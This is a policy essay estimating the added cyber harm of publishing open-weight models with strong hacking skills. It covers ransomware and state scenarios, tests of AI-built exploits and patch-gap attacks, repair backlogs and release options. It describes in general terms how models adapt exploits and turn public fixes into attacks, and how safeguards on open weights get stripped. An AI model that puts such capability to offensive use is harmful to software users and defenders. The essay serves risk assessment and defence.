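Training a model to a given level of ability also takes less computation over time. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of language performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, it falls to an eighth in two years, so a limit on computation that once stopped all but the largest companies no longer does. Lambert also sees models with strong hacking skills getting smaller. GLM-5.3 is about a third the size of Kimi K3 and much better at building exploits.

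## Estimating the harm that a release adds

As models with strong hacking skills get smaller and cheaper, more attackers can run one. Some of these attackers would have succeeded without a model, for example by using a stolen password, so their attacks do not count towards the marginal risk of a release. Kapoor and colleagues (2024) set out a framework for estimating marginal risk when developers publish the weights of general-purpose models.

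### From an ability to an estimate

Applied to hacking, the framework comes down to five steps:

1. Name the attacker and the attack. "Criminals" is too broad, while "a gang that extorts mid-sized companies" is narrow enough to put numbers on.
2. Establish what this attacker can already do with ordinary tools, closed models and exploits or access bought from others.
3. Estimate what the new weights add.
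4. Subtract what defenders gain from the same weights.
5. State how uncertain each figure is and which ones could change the answer.

The baseline in step 2 differs between stages of an attack. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (June 2026) pointed out that researchers without Mythos could already find many of the bugs it was finding. An open model that only found bugs would therefore add little harm. Far fewer people can build exploits, so an open model that builds them could add more.

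For one attacker, the arithmetic is short. Let B be the number of victims a year without the release, G the number the release adds, and d the share of attacks that defenders stop only because they have the open weights too. Then:

net change in victims = (B + G) × (1 − d) − B

G leaves out anyone whom another attacker would have hit anyway, and d leaves out whatever defenders could already do with closed models.

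### A ransomware gang

Suppose the attacker is a ransomware gang that targets mid-sized companies. It already has several ways in. It can pay access brokers, who sell entry to networks that somebody else has broken into. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* describes these brokers as part of a criminal economy with its own payment channels and weapons markets. The gang can also use a closed model until the provider notices. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Bans ChatGPT Accounts Used by Russian, Iranian, and Chinese Hacker Groups* (2025) reports that one Russian-speaking group opened a new ChatGPT account for each small improvement to its malware, then abandoned the account.

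The figures in this example are assumed. Without the open model, the gang works through 50 networks a year and extorts one company in ten, so five companies lose $1 million each. The open model then writes exploits that let the gang into 30 more networks.

If the gang has no staff to spare, it still works through only 50 networks and has five victims. It buys access to 30 fewer networks, which saves it $90,000 if brokers charge $3,000 per network. If the model can also do enough of the work inside the networks, the gang gets through all 80 and has eight victims. If another gang would have hit one of the extra three anyway, the release adds two victims.

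Assume also that companies use the open model to close holes and so stop 10% of the attacks that would have succeeded. The net change is:

no spare staff: (5 + 0) × 0.9 − 5 = −0.5 victims

model does the inside work: (5 + 2) × 0.9 − 5 = +1.3 victims

The same exploits therefore save $0.5 million a year or cost $1.3 million, depending on who does the work after the break-in. In the worse case, defenders would have to stop 29% of attacks to cancel the harm.

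GLM-5.3 completed only three of Irregular's 13 simulated intrusions, so a gang using it would still need skilled people for most networks. Saxe is more worried, and was already worried about GLM-5.2. He argues that no single task limits most of the criminal economy, so a private model that helps a little with many tasks could change that economy deeply. If he is right, measuring only exploit-building will underestimate G.

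The example also covers only one existing gang. A full estimate would add up the harm from many gangs and include newcomers who could not have attacked anyone before the release. The number of newcomers is probably the hardest figure to estimate, since they have no record to extrapolate from.

### An intelligence service

A capable state has different limits. Suppose its intelligence service keeps ten zero-day exploits for reading foreign officials' phones. It has its own exploit writers and can also buy exploits from brokers. It does not need to make money from a breach, but it loses an exploit whenever someone else finds the flaw and reports it.

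Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that other people independently find about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. AI-assisted searching has probably raised that rate. In August 2026 the security company Calif reported a serious flaw in PHP, the language behind about 70% of websites. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause on the same day, and the security company Wiz reported another way to exploit the flaw 13 days later, according to @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？*.

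Assume that defenders with closed models already raise the yearly rediscovery rate to 20%. Assume that an open model lets the service build two more exploits, but also lets outsiders raise the rate to 30%. After a year the service has:

without the release: 10 × 0.80 = 8.0 exploits

with the release: (10 + 2) × 0.70 = 8.4 exploits

The holder of the exploits gains almost nothing from the release. With the old 5.7% rate as the baseline, it would have had 9.4 exploits without the release, and publishing the weights would seem to reduce that number by one. But that calculation credits the open model with discoveries that closed models would have made anyway.

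The count of exploits also matters less to a state that wants to cause disruption in a crisis. Such a state needs many working exploits for a few days and will not care much if defenders find them a month later. The result does not carry over to smaller states with few exploit writers either, because two additional exploits might double their stock.

### What a working exploit leaves undone

The PHP flaws, known together as PHP2Shell, show how much work can remain once an exploit exists. They allow an outsider to run code on a web server without logging in. But the exploit depends on how the server arranges its memory, which varies with the version of PHP, its extensions and the software in front of it. An attacker has to adapt it to each type of target without being able to inspect the server.

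In *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?*, the security company Hacktron gave five models a working exploit for one set-up and asked them to adapt it to another. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in three and a half hours for about $100, and GPT-5.6 Sol in just over six hours for $131. GLM-5.3 could run code on a local copy but had not broken into the remote server after 20 hours. Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never completed the first step, which was to make the server leak some of its memory.

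Hacktron describes one run per model against one target, and its researchers have used closed models to build well-known exploits, so the ranking is tentative. Still, GLM-5.3 roughly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits for V8, but failed at a task that a later Mythos model finished in an afternoon.

People found it hard too. The owner of an unpatched PHP server offered a Bitcoin prize, eventually worth about $2,000, to anyone who could break in. Someone did so after about 19 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bitcoin reward offered to anyone who could break into an unpatched server*. Hacktron notes that for roughly the first ten of those hours, the server's setup made the flawed code unreachable.

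An attacker who gets code to run may still have too little access. In one campaign, attackers combined PHP2Shell with a separate flaw in Linux to take full control of firewalls made by Palo Alto Networks. Attackers also have to avoid notice, which is difficult when a blind attack takes many requests and a wrong guess crashes the target program. Amazon runs decoy servers, called honeypots, to record such attempts.

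Attackers also have to make money from what they steal. Hacktron argues that stolen source code and customer data are hard to sell, while cryptocurrency and the tokens that pay for AI services can be converted directly into cash. An exploit-building model should therefore add the most harm where attackers can spend what they steal. The added harm may be much smaller for a company whose only valuable secret is its source code, unless the thief is a competitor or a state.

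Hacktron offers two reasons why so few attackers used the PHP flaws successfully: crime is risky and hard to profit from, and open models are not yet good enough. If the main obstacle is the risk and the difficulty of making money, a better open model will change little, but if it is the models' lack of skill, the harm could rise sharply once an open model can do what Mythos 5.1 did in that test.

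### Known uses by attackers

Most of the well-documented cases of attackers using AI involve closed models. Besides the Russian-speaking malware writers, OpenAI banned accounts it linked to two Chinese state groups, APT5 and APT15. The account holders had used ChatGPT to fix configurations, write software and set up servers, The Hacker News reported. Saxe cites two more cases that Anthropic published, one of extortion and one of espionage, both involving Claude.

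In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, confirmed that attackers had used an open-weight model in malware called LameHug. It linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to the Russian state group APT28. The malware sent written instructions to the model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, and ran the commands it got back to collect information and documents from the infected computer. The attackers reached the model through Hugging Face's online service, so a third party could have cut them off. They used the model for routine work that needed no exploit.

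A month later, the security company ESET announced it had found ransomware built to use gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The ransomware turned out to be a research prototype from New York University.

Criminals also sell each other tools such as WormGPT and GhostGPT, built from publicly available models. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMs Fall Short in Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation* covered a 2025 study by the security company Forescout, which tested 50 models and read what criminals wrote about them in underground forums. All 16 open-source models did poorly. Experienced criminals were mostly sceptical of the models, and the enthusiasm came from beginners. Those findings predate GLM-5.2 by almost a year, so they provide a baseline rather than a measure of the present risk.

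AI may have written the exploit used in the firewall attacks of October 2026. The security company Dream Research found signs of AI-assisted tools on the attackers' server but had no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit, according to Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on*. Even proof that AI wrote it would not show whether the model was open or closed.

These cases are a skewed sample because OpenAI and Anthropic can see what their customers do and report misuse. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that researchers struggle to track where open models spread and how people use them. If an attacker runs GLM-5.3 on a private server, investigators will usually find out only if they seize the machine or the attacker leaves files behind. The small number of confirmed cases is therefore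 weak evidence that attackers rarely use open models, but there is no good evidence that they often do either. Lbath and colleagues found no source that attributes a measurable share of break-ins to AI agents of any kind.

### The disclosures of October 2026

So many serious flaws became public in the second half of October 2026 that security workers called the month "Black October". Hacktron followed the main ones for two weeks:

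| What was affected | Fix or block | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| PHP | 21 October | First attempt on 17 October; attackers took over 24 firewalls |
| Brotli, a data compression library | 21 October | US government lists it as exploited; the one documented attempt failed in all 50 laboratory replays |
| Plex, a home media server | Early August | Attackers installed cryptocurrency miners from 17 October |
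| GitLab, a platform for software developers | 21 October | None reported |
| GitLab, an earlier flaw | 12 October | Attempts detected, including one on the Alpine Linux project |
| eMudhra, which issues website certificates | 17 October | None reported |

Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 vulnerabilities in its October update, up from nearly 1,000 in September, and attributed the high number to AI bug-hunting. Attackers were already using one of them, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). By then, Microsoft had fixed more than 4,000 vulnerabilities that year, while the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities had gained 26 Microsoft entries.

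The PHP flaws attracted the most attacks. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* reported that Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, saw tens of thousands of attempts in the first 45 minutes after disclosure and eventually millions. But three weeks after the fix, only a handful of break-ins had been confirmed, most of them on firewalls whose management pages were open to the internet, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*. Later reports may raise that number. The security company Check Point reported attacks on organisations in several countries in November, according to CNews' *Positive Technologies представила ноябрьский дайджест трендовых уязвимостей* (2026).

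Counting break-ins also leaves out the disruption caused by precautions. The UK took 32 government services offline, mostly while staff installed the update, and Australia's cyber agency took down the website where it published its advice.

Where the tools are known, defenders made the discoveries using closed models. Sundararajan's *Black October* reports that Calif found the PHP flaws with OpenAI's help under a programme called Patch the Planet, and that Wiz used in-house models. ITPro reported that a human researcher chose where to look, building on a similar bug from 2004. Hacktron counts the finder of the critical GitLab flaws among researchers with access to leading closed models. The eMudhra failure needed no advanced AI, because the company had generated secret keys so badly that one of them was the number 4.

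The wider records support the same conclusion. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 new entries in the public vulnerability list from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Entries that companies and projects issued for their own software rose 2.8 times, while those from outsiders such as independent researchers rose 1.6 times. If open models had caused most of the surge by letting strangers search other people's code, the outsiders' entries should have risen faster.

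Open models may still have contributed. Only 2.4 to 2.8% of the 2026 entries list an AI system as the finder, but most list no tool at all. First-time finders received 70% of the credits, up from 51% in 2025, and some of them may well have used open models.

No public evidence links the October disclosures mainly to open models, and much of the evidence links them to defenders' own searches. The attacks that followed are harder to attribute. A fix shows attackers where the flaw was, and an open model can help them exploit it before everyone has installed the fix. Attackers may therefore have used open models to try to exploit flaws that defenders had found with closed ones, but no investigation has yet shown this.

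It is also unclear how the attacks began so early. Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the PHP flaws on 17 October, four days before the fix, and could not say how the attacker had learned the details. But the PHP Foundation's director said there had been no reported exploitation before the fix, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security*. Calif had accidentally published a video of the attack, and the security company Chainguard had released the corrected software too soon, but @IT places both mistakes in the last days before the fix, so they probably do not explain the attempt Amazon recorded.

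### Whether attacks are coming sooner

If AI makes exploits easier to build, attacks should start sooner after a flaw becomes known. Two security companies publish figures on this that seem to conflict. Mandiant measures the average time from a fix to the first known attack. It fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023, and to an estimated minus seven days in 2025, meaning that the first known attack came a week before the fix on average. VulnCheck finds that, among exploited vulnerabilities, the share attacked on or before the day of disclosure has stayed flat. Lbath and colleagues, who compare the two, found the same in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, where the share was 24 to 30% every year from 2022 to 2026.

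Both can be true, because an average responds to how early attacks begin and a share does not. Take ten exploited flaws, with invented numbers. In one year attackers use three of them ten days before the fix and seven of them ten days after it:

(3 × −10 + 7 × 10) / 10 = +4 days

The next year they use the same three 60 days before the fix, and nothing else changes:

(3 × −60 + 7 × 10) / 10 = −11 days

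The average time from fix to exploitation becomes negative, even though attackers exploited 30% of the flaws before the fix in both years. A few long-running secret attacks can cause this without attackers getting faster in general.

The companies also measure the delay from different events. For the Plex flaws in October, it was more than two months from the fix but about one day from the publication of the technical details.

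Both figures provide little evidence about open-weight models. Most of the fall in Mandiant's average came before AI systems were finding vulnerabilities in real software, and Mandiant's latest figure is for 2025. The catalogue figures for 2026 cover vulnerabilities published up to mid-July, about six weeks before Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights. They count against the idea that the AI models of early 2026 had already sped up attacks, but they cannot show how GLM-5.3 affected them.

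The average and the share also cover only flaws that somebody exploited. If attackers exploited twice as many flaws at the same speed, neither would change, even though the harm would double.

### Lambert's claim and Anthropic's warning

When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing in April, it warned that abilities like Mythos Preview's would soon spread, possibly to people who would not use them safely, and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". Lambert argued a few weeks before his essay of 30 October that this fear had been wrong, and that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had come out with open weights in April. GLM-5.3 had since reached the same level, its weights had been public for over a month, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed.

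Even then, Lambert expected a clear increase in security incidents, which would speed up an existing trend rather than create a new kind of danger. After the October disclosures he largely stood by this but said he was nervous. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the whole industry works with software, and he gave more credit to people who had predicted a period of instability. He took a report that emergency security teams were strained as a sign that the system was working. The strain is also a sign that defending against the surge is costly, and an estimate of harm should include those costs.

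The revision does not fix a gap in his argument. GLM-5.3's release in late August is a poor proxy for an open release of Mythos Preview in April, because Anthropic's partners had by then spent more than four months finding and fixing flaws. With an open release in April, attackers and defenders would have started at the same time. A quiet September could mean that the danger was small, that restricting Mythos Preview had worked, or that attackers needed more than a month to learn to use GLM-5.3.

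Anthropic's warning is also difficult to test because it gives no date and no amount of harm, so a period with little harm could not refute it. The warning may not conflict with Lambert's position. If losses from hacking rose by a third over the next year, Lambert could call that the acceleration he expected and Anthropic could call it severe.

Anthropic's warning would be supported only if the number of victims rose above its earlier trend after August 2026. The rise should be steepest in attacks that need newly built exploits, since password theft was already easy, and some of it should come from groups that had never managed such attacks. Investigators would also have to find that attackers used self-hosted models in a fair number of the break-ins. Otherwise, closed models or the large number of newly disclosed flaws could explain the rise equally well. In the US catalogue, the share of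 flaws exploited by the day of disclosure should climb well above 30%, or many more entries should appear each month.

Lambert's view holds only if the number of victims and the losses stay near their earlier trend for a year or more, including after open models can adapt exploits such as PHP2Shell. He would also have to say in advance how large an increase he would still consider fine.

Lambert's claim about April needs a separate test, which researchers could run now. They could give GLM-5.3 the versions of major programs that people were using in April and count how many of the serious flaws that developers fixed before late August it can find and exploit. A low count would support Lambert's claim, while a high one would mean that the months of restricted access gave developers time to block real attacks. The researchers would have to check that GLM-5.3 had not learned about the fixes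 in training.

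## Using the head start to find and fix flaws

Withholding a model prevents attacks only if developers fix flaws and users install the fixes before attackers have a similar model. Someone has to find each flaw, confirm it, report it to the software's maintainers, write and test a fix, release it, and install it on every affected machine. AI has made finding flaws much faster, but the later steps still depend largely on people and release schedules, and flaws have piled up at those steps.

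### From discovery to installation

The whole sequence worked well in Firefox. Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 reported a memory flaw in the browser's JavaScript engine after 20 minutes of work. Anthropic says one of its researchers reproduced the flaw on a separate machine and two colleagues checked it again. They then sent a report to Mozilla, which makes Firefox, with a patch that Claude had written. Anthropic went on to file 112 reports, in bulk at Mozilla's request, and Mozilla fixed most of the reported problems in Firefox 148.

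Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that an early version of Mythos Preview found 271 vulnerabilities that were fixed in Firefox 150, compared with 22 from the earlier work with Opus 4.6. Some of the gain came from code that older tools had covered badly. Fuzzing, the method behind OSS-Fuzz, rarely finds flaws that let an attacker out of the browser's sandbox. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), AI analysis covers that code much more fully.

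Mozilla has paid engineers who know the code, and it can send updates straight to users. Other companies that fix their own software have similar advantages. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities.

In open-source projects, which often rely on volunteers, the work slows down after a possible flaw is found. Anthropic pays six outside security firms to reproduce the possible flaws its models find, judge how serious they are and write them up, and it says this human review is what limits its pace. In May it said that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, and that some had asked it to report flaws more slowly. AI can draft a patch in minutes, but a maintainer still has to check whether it breaks something else, and will have to look after the changed code for years.

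### What Project Glasswing fixed

Anthropic keeps a public dashboard for its scans of open-source software. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied some of its May figures to a security mailing list, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November:

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
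| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Installed by users | Not counted | Not counted |

By November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the possible flaws and confirmed 94% of them. The 94% includes bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that maintainers will probably never fix. Anthropic had also sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings.

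Maintainers had fixed only 12% of the reported flaws. In May, when the share was 6%, Anthropic explained that most reports were less than 90 days old, that it had probably missed some fixes, and that maintainers were overloaded. The age of the reports no longer explains much, because even if all 629 fixes had gone to flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those early reports would still have had no known fix more than five months later. Some of them were duplicates that needed no fix, but maintainers are evidently overloaded.

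VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a stricter and lower count of fixes. It found 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, only 15 more than in September, along with 1,654 marked as duplicates and 419 withdrawn. The dashboard's 629 is probably closer to the true number because it includes every fix Anthropic knows of, but Anthropic should explain why its two published counts differ.

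These figures leave out most of Project Glasswing, because its partners mainly searched their own software. In May Anthropic reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* gives a later total of at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities of all severities between April and July, based on a survey of some partners. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher. The partners can probably fix their own code faster than volunteers can, and Palo Alto Networks shipped five times its usual number of patches in a release that spring. But outsiders can't tell how many of the 129,000 flaws still need fixing.

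The security expert Bruce Schneier objected to this in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, writing that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures without the details behind them. The ledger addresses part of his objection. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the full description. Outsiders can later use the hash to check that the description has not changed, but they cannot use it to tell whether the flaw was worth fixing.

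My Big Plunge reported that Z.ai runs a similar effort and has started a public ledger for the vulnerabilities it claimed in August. Its count of published flaws is not comparable with Anthropic's 629, because a published flaw may not have been fixed. OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme helped to find the PHP flaws of October. This shows that the programme can find serious flaws, but not how many it has helped to fix.

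### How many flaws remain open

The dashboard provides enough to estimate what a longer head start would achieve. Between May and November, Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month and maintainers fixed about 100. Let F be the number reported each month, R the number fixed each month, and d the delay in months between a fix and its installation. If the rates stay constant, the number still open on users' machines after T months is:

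open flaws = F × T − R × (T − d)

The values of T in the table come from AISI's estimates of the capability lag, and F stays at 650. The installation delays are invented, and so is the higher repair rate of 520 a month, which would mean fixing 80% of the flaws Anthropic reports.

| Fixes a month | Installation delay | Open after 4 months | After 7 months | After 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 month | 2,300 | 3,950 | 5,600 |
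| 520 | 1 month | 1,040 | 1,430 | 1,820 |
| 520 | 3 months | 2,080 | 2,470 | 2,860 |

At the measured rate, extending the head start from four months to ten raises the number of flaws closed on users' machines from 300 to 900, while about 86% of the reported flaws stay open. These flaws existed before anyone reported them, so the growing backlog does not in itself mean growing danger. Faster repairs would do more good than the extra six months, since at 520 fixes a month even a four-month head start closes 1,560 flaws.

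The real number of unfixed flaws could be lower, since some reports are wrong or duplicate others. It could also be much higher, because Anthropic's models had flagged more than 30,000 possible flaws that no outside firm had reviewed. Maintainers seem to fix the more dangerous flaws first. By May they had fixed 14% of the high- and critical-severity flaws reported to them, compared with 6% of all reported flaws.

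Fixing flaws faster also gives attackers more fixes to learn from before users install them. At any moment, R × d flaws have a public fix that users have not installed. That is 100 flaws at the measured rate with a one-month delay, and 1,560 at 520 fixes a month with a three-month delay.

### Epoch AI's test of the patch gap

Firefox has millions of lines of code, and a security fix may change only a few of them, so anyone who compares the code before and after the fix has very little to search for the flaw. The time between a fix becoming publicly visible and its installation on users' machines is called the patch gap. Exploiting this gap used to require rare expertise or access to one of the strongest closed models.

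In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) describe how Epoch AI tested in the autumn of 2026 whether an open-weight model could now do this. They gave GLM-5.3 only the information that was public when each Firefox version came out, including fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. The model had up to 48 hours to build a web page that could read a file on a visitor's computer. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, and the computing cost about $1,000 per version. The fastest attempt took 12 hours.

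Exploiting the newly visible flaw was usually only the first step. In one attempt, GLM-5.3 used it to read and change memory inside the browser, but Firefox's other protections still kept the file out of reach. The model worked out why its attempts were crashing, dropped approaches that failed and added further stages until the page worked. None of the companies serving the model, including Z.ai, blocked any of this. The researchers had described the task as a security exercise, but a criminal could do the same.

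The six successes out of six do not establish a general rule, because all the attacks on the most recent versions combined a newly fixed flaw with the same second, unpublished flaw. Mozilla fixed that second flaw on 27 October, after Epoch AI reported it, so later attacks should be harder. Ament and colleagues meant to imitate an unsophisticated attacker, but they spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in all, including early tests and building a realistic environment. A beginner would struggle to reproduce that work, but a criminal group that had done it once could attack each new release for about $1,000.

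Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. This suggests Chrome is a harder target, though Ament and colleagues warn that better prompts or a stronger open model might succeed. The cheap GLM-5.3-Flash trial that Kumari describes did exploit a Chrome flaw, but a person helped and the flaw had already been disclosed, so the trial doesn't contradict Epoch AI's result.

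Keeping source code secret offers limited protection. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Mythos Preview built working exploits from eight of 18 Firefox patches. The model also built eight complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code Microsoft does not publish. Epoch AI has not tested open-weight models on turning patches into exploits but expects them to get better at it.

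Software makers can narrow the gap by keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship, moving fixes from test versions to the main release sooner, and not publishing several fixes at once if an attacker could combine the flaws. Each of these measures has drawbacks. For example, fewer people review a private fix before it ships, and a fix that spends less time in a test version is more likely to break something.

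Firefox and Chrome now both ship updates every week, but that still leaves time to exploit most flaws after their fixes become public. If fixes become public at an even rate through the week and each ships in the next release, an attacker who needs 48 hours could exploit 71% of the flaws before the update, and one who needs 12 hours could exploit 93%. These shares would be smaller if Mozilla held fixes back until the day before release, which would take less work than releasing daily.

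### Defenders who miss the head start

Unlike browsers, many products do not update themselves. In the spring, Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use, and built an exploit that would let an attacker impersonate a bank's website. The wolfSSL project fixed the flaw, but a fix to a library reaches a device only after the manufacturer includes it in an update and the owner installs it. If the manufacturer has gone out of business or stopped supporting the device, there will be no update. Publishing the fix then leaves the device's owner worse off, because it helps attackers.

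Hospitals have a milder version of the same problem. A scanner or an infusion pump may need the manufacturer's approval before anyone changes its software, and staff have to take it out of use for the update. Small firms often have nobody assigned to follow security news. Hospitals and small firms mostly run software that other people wrote, so a model that finds flaws would do little for them. They need someone to tell them which updates matter and to install them safely.

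Volunteer maintainers do get help finding flaws, sometimes more than they can handle. *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* (Gooding, 2026) describes Anthropic's free OSS Scanner, which sends a list of flaws and proposed fixes to projects that sign up. VulnCheck counts 34 published reports to curl, 19 of which the project decided were not vulnerabilities. In Anthropic's own check, only one of 97 serious findings in 48 projects was a false alarm, according to The Geek. Both results can be right, because curl's code has few easy flaws left and a real bug may not meet a project's definition of a vulnerability. Maintainers have to read the reports whether or not they describe vulnerabilities.

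Open-weight models could help some of these defenders. traeai reports that Z.ai released OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for vulnerabilities. A small software company can use OpenVuln even if no vetted programme would admit it, or run the model itself to avoid giving an outside company a list of its unfixed flaws. The model can also check incoming reports, draft patches or read through logs after a break-in, as GLM-5.2 did for Hugging Face.

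However, a defender who waits for the open model starts on the same day as the attackers and still has to write, ship and install the fix. An attacker needs only one working flaw, so the defender has to close them all. Mozilla expects the balance to shift toward defenders in the long run. It argues that attackers have always profited from flaws that only a skilled person could find, and that these will run out once machines can find them cheaply. The argument is plausible for a browser with a full-time security team but much weaker for a router that has not been updated since its owner bought it.

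### Paying for repairs and speeding up updates

More money for maintainers looks like the best use of public funds, because repair is the slowest step that money can speed up. A rough estimate with invented inputs shows the scale. If each of the 650 monthly reports takes three working days to check and fix, the work needs about 100 full-time people. At $150,000 a year each, they would cost $15 million a year, which is small compared with the free use, worth up to $100 million, that Anthropic promised Project Glasswing. The estimate covers only Anthropic's reports, though, and the harder problem is finding people who know the code of 680 different projects. Anthropic supports Alpha-Omega, a project that helps maintainers sort through bug reports, and gives maintainers access to Claude for writing fixes, but neither replaces paid working time.

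Disclosure rules also need to change, since they date from when people found flaws more slowly. By convention, a finder publishes a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a fix if the fix comes sooner. With a four-month head start, any flaw found after the first month can still be unfixed and within its deadline when the open model is released. Shorter deadlines would help with companies that can meet them, but with overloaded volunteers, they would mostly lead finders to publish flaws that have no fix.

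A better rule for volunteers would limit how many reports a finder may send at once and require the finder to confirm them, remove duplicates and put the most serious first. Finders also need to coordinate with each other. VulnCheck found that maintainers had fixed some of the flaws in Anthropic's ledger before Anthropic reported them. In one case, the startup AISLE had already supplied a fix for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. A confidential register that all the laboratories could check would spare maintainers some of this repeated work, though it would also be a very attractive target for theft. Maintainers had not responded to 1,452 of Anthropic's 5,087 reports by November, so someone else needs permission to publish a fix when a project does not answer.

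Faster installation matters more as repairs speed up. In the calculation above, cutting the installation delay from three months to one closes only 200 more flaws when maintainers fix 100 a month, but 1,040 more when they fix 520. Automatic updates remove most of the delay for ordinary users. Organisations that test every update first have good reason to, because a faulty update can stop a hospital's systems just as an attack can. They could still install security fixes separately from new features, which are more likely to cause problems.

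Wider vetted access is most useful to people who can fix the flaws they find. CNA reports that the programme Anthropic opened in October lets operators of critical infrastructure, open-source maintainers and researchers with a record of reported flaws apply to its Defense tier. Access would clearly help them. Giving more outsiders tools to scan other people's code would mainly add to the reports waiting to be fixed, unless they also send fixes that maintainers trust.

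National cyber agencies can reach organisations that these measures don't help. Anthropic refers network defenders to existing controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, such as safer default settings, a second proof of identity at login and thorough logs. These controls make break-ins harder to carry out or easier to notice, even when a flaw has no fix. For devices that nobody will ever update, the useful guidance is to disconnect them from the internet or replace them, though small firms and hospitals may need money to follow it.

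Developers can also remove the code that attackers reach first. Anthropic examined 25 open-source projects for unnecessarily exposed features, according to TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues*. In OpenSSH, a standard tool for controlling computers remotely, people who had not logged in could reach 4,500 lines of experimental code that was supposed to be switched off. The project's fix put about 20% of the code, and any undiscovered flaws in it, out of their reach.

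## Deciding whether and how to publish weights

Security fixes take weeks or months to reach users. A developer that has just finished a model with strong hacking skills can affect how much of that time defenders get, and it has options besides publishing the weights or withholding them.

| Choice | Example | What the developer can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | Only the copy it hosts |
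| Test, then publish | OpenAI's gpt-oss, August 2025 | Only the copy it hosts |
| Give partners a head start, then publish | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Everything, until the weights are out |
| Publish a smaller model and only host the larger one | Mistral Small 3.1 and Medium 3, spring 2025 | Everything about the larger model |
| Offer only a hosted service | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Safeguards, prices and who may use it |
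| Withhold | The full GPT-2, from February 2019 | Everything |

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a developer can still release a closed model's weights later. A developer that is unsure of the risk therefore has a reason to start with a hosted service.

They also suggest letting only approved users download the weights. This is a weak restriction because one recipient can pass the files on to everyone. Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and somebody posted the weights publicly about a week later. Publishing a smaller model doesn't guarantee safety either, since GLM-5.3-Flash built a working exploit in Anthropic's $20 trial.

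### Assessing the model before release

Two proposals from 2026 describe how a developer should assess a model before publishing it. One is by Tse and colleagues at Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. The other is a master's project at Tsinghua University. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) concentrates on the first step, describing the attackers.

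Zhang's attacker profile has six parts: technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The developer should fill it in before testing, much as medical researchers register their analysis before a trial. Otherwise it can look at the results and then choose an attacker who would have failed. Suppose the profile describes a gang of ten with experience of break-ins, no exploit writers, $100,000 and three months. A test that stops after $500 of computing would be weak evidence of what the gang could do.

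Tse and colleagues sort misusers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and groups with resources like those of an AI developer. They warn against considering each group alone. A professional team can strip out a model's safeguards and publish the result, and ordinary users can then download it. The model's developer should therefore assume that ordinary users will have a version that experts have altered.

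The second step is for the developer to retrain and edit the model to bring out its most dangerous abilities, then test that version. Tse and colleagues argue that developers should do this in addition to ordinary tests, which show only the least a misuser could get from the weights.

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tested what a capable misuser could do with the weights. They trained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The retrained model still did worse than o3, an older closed model that OpenAI had rated below its High risk level.

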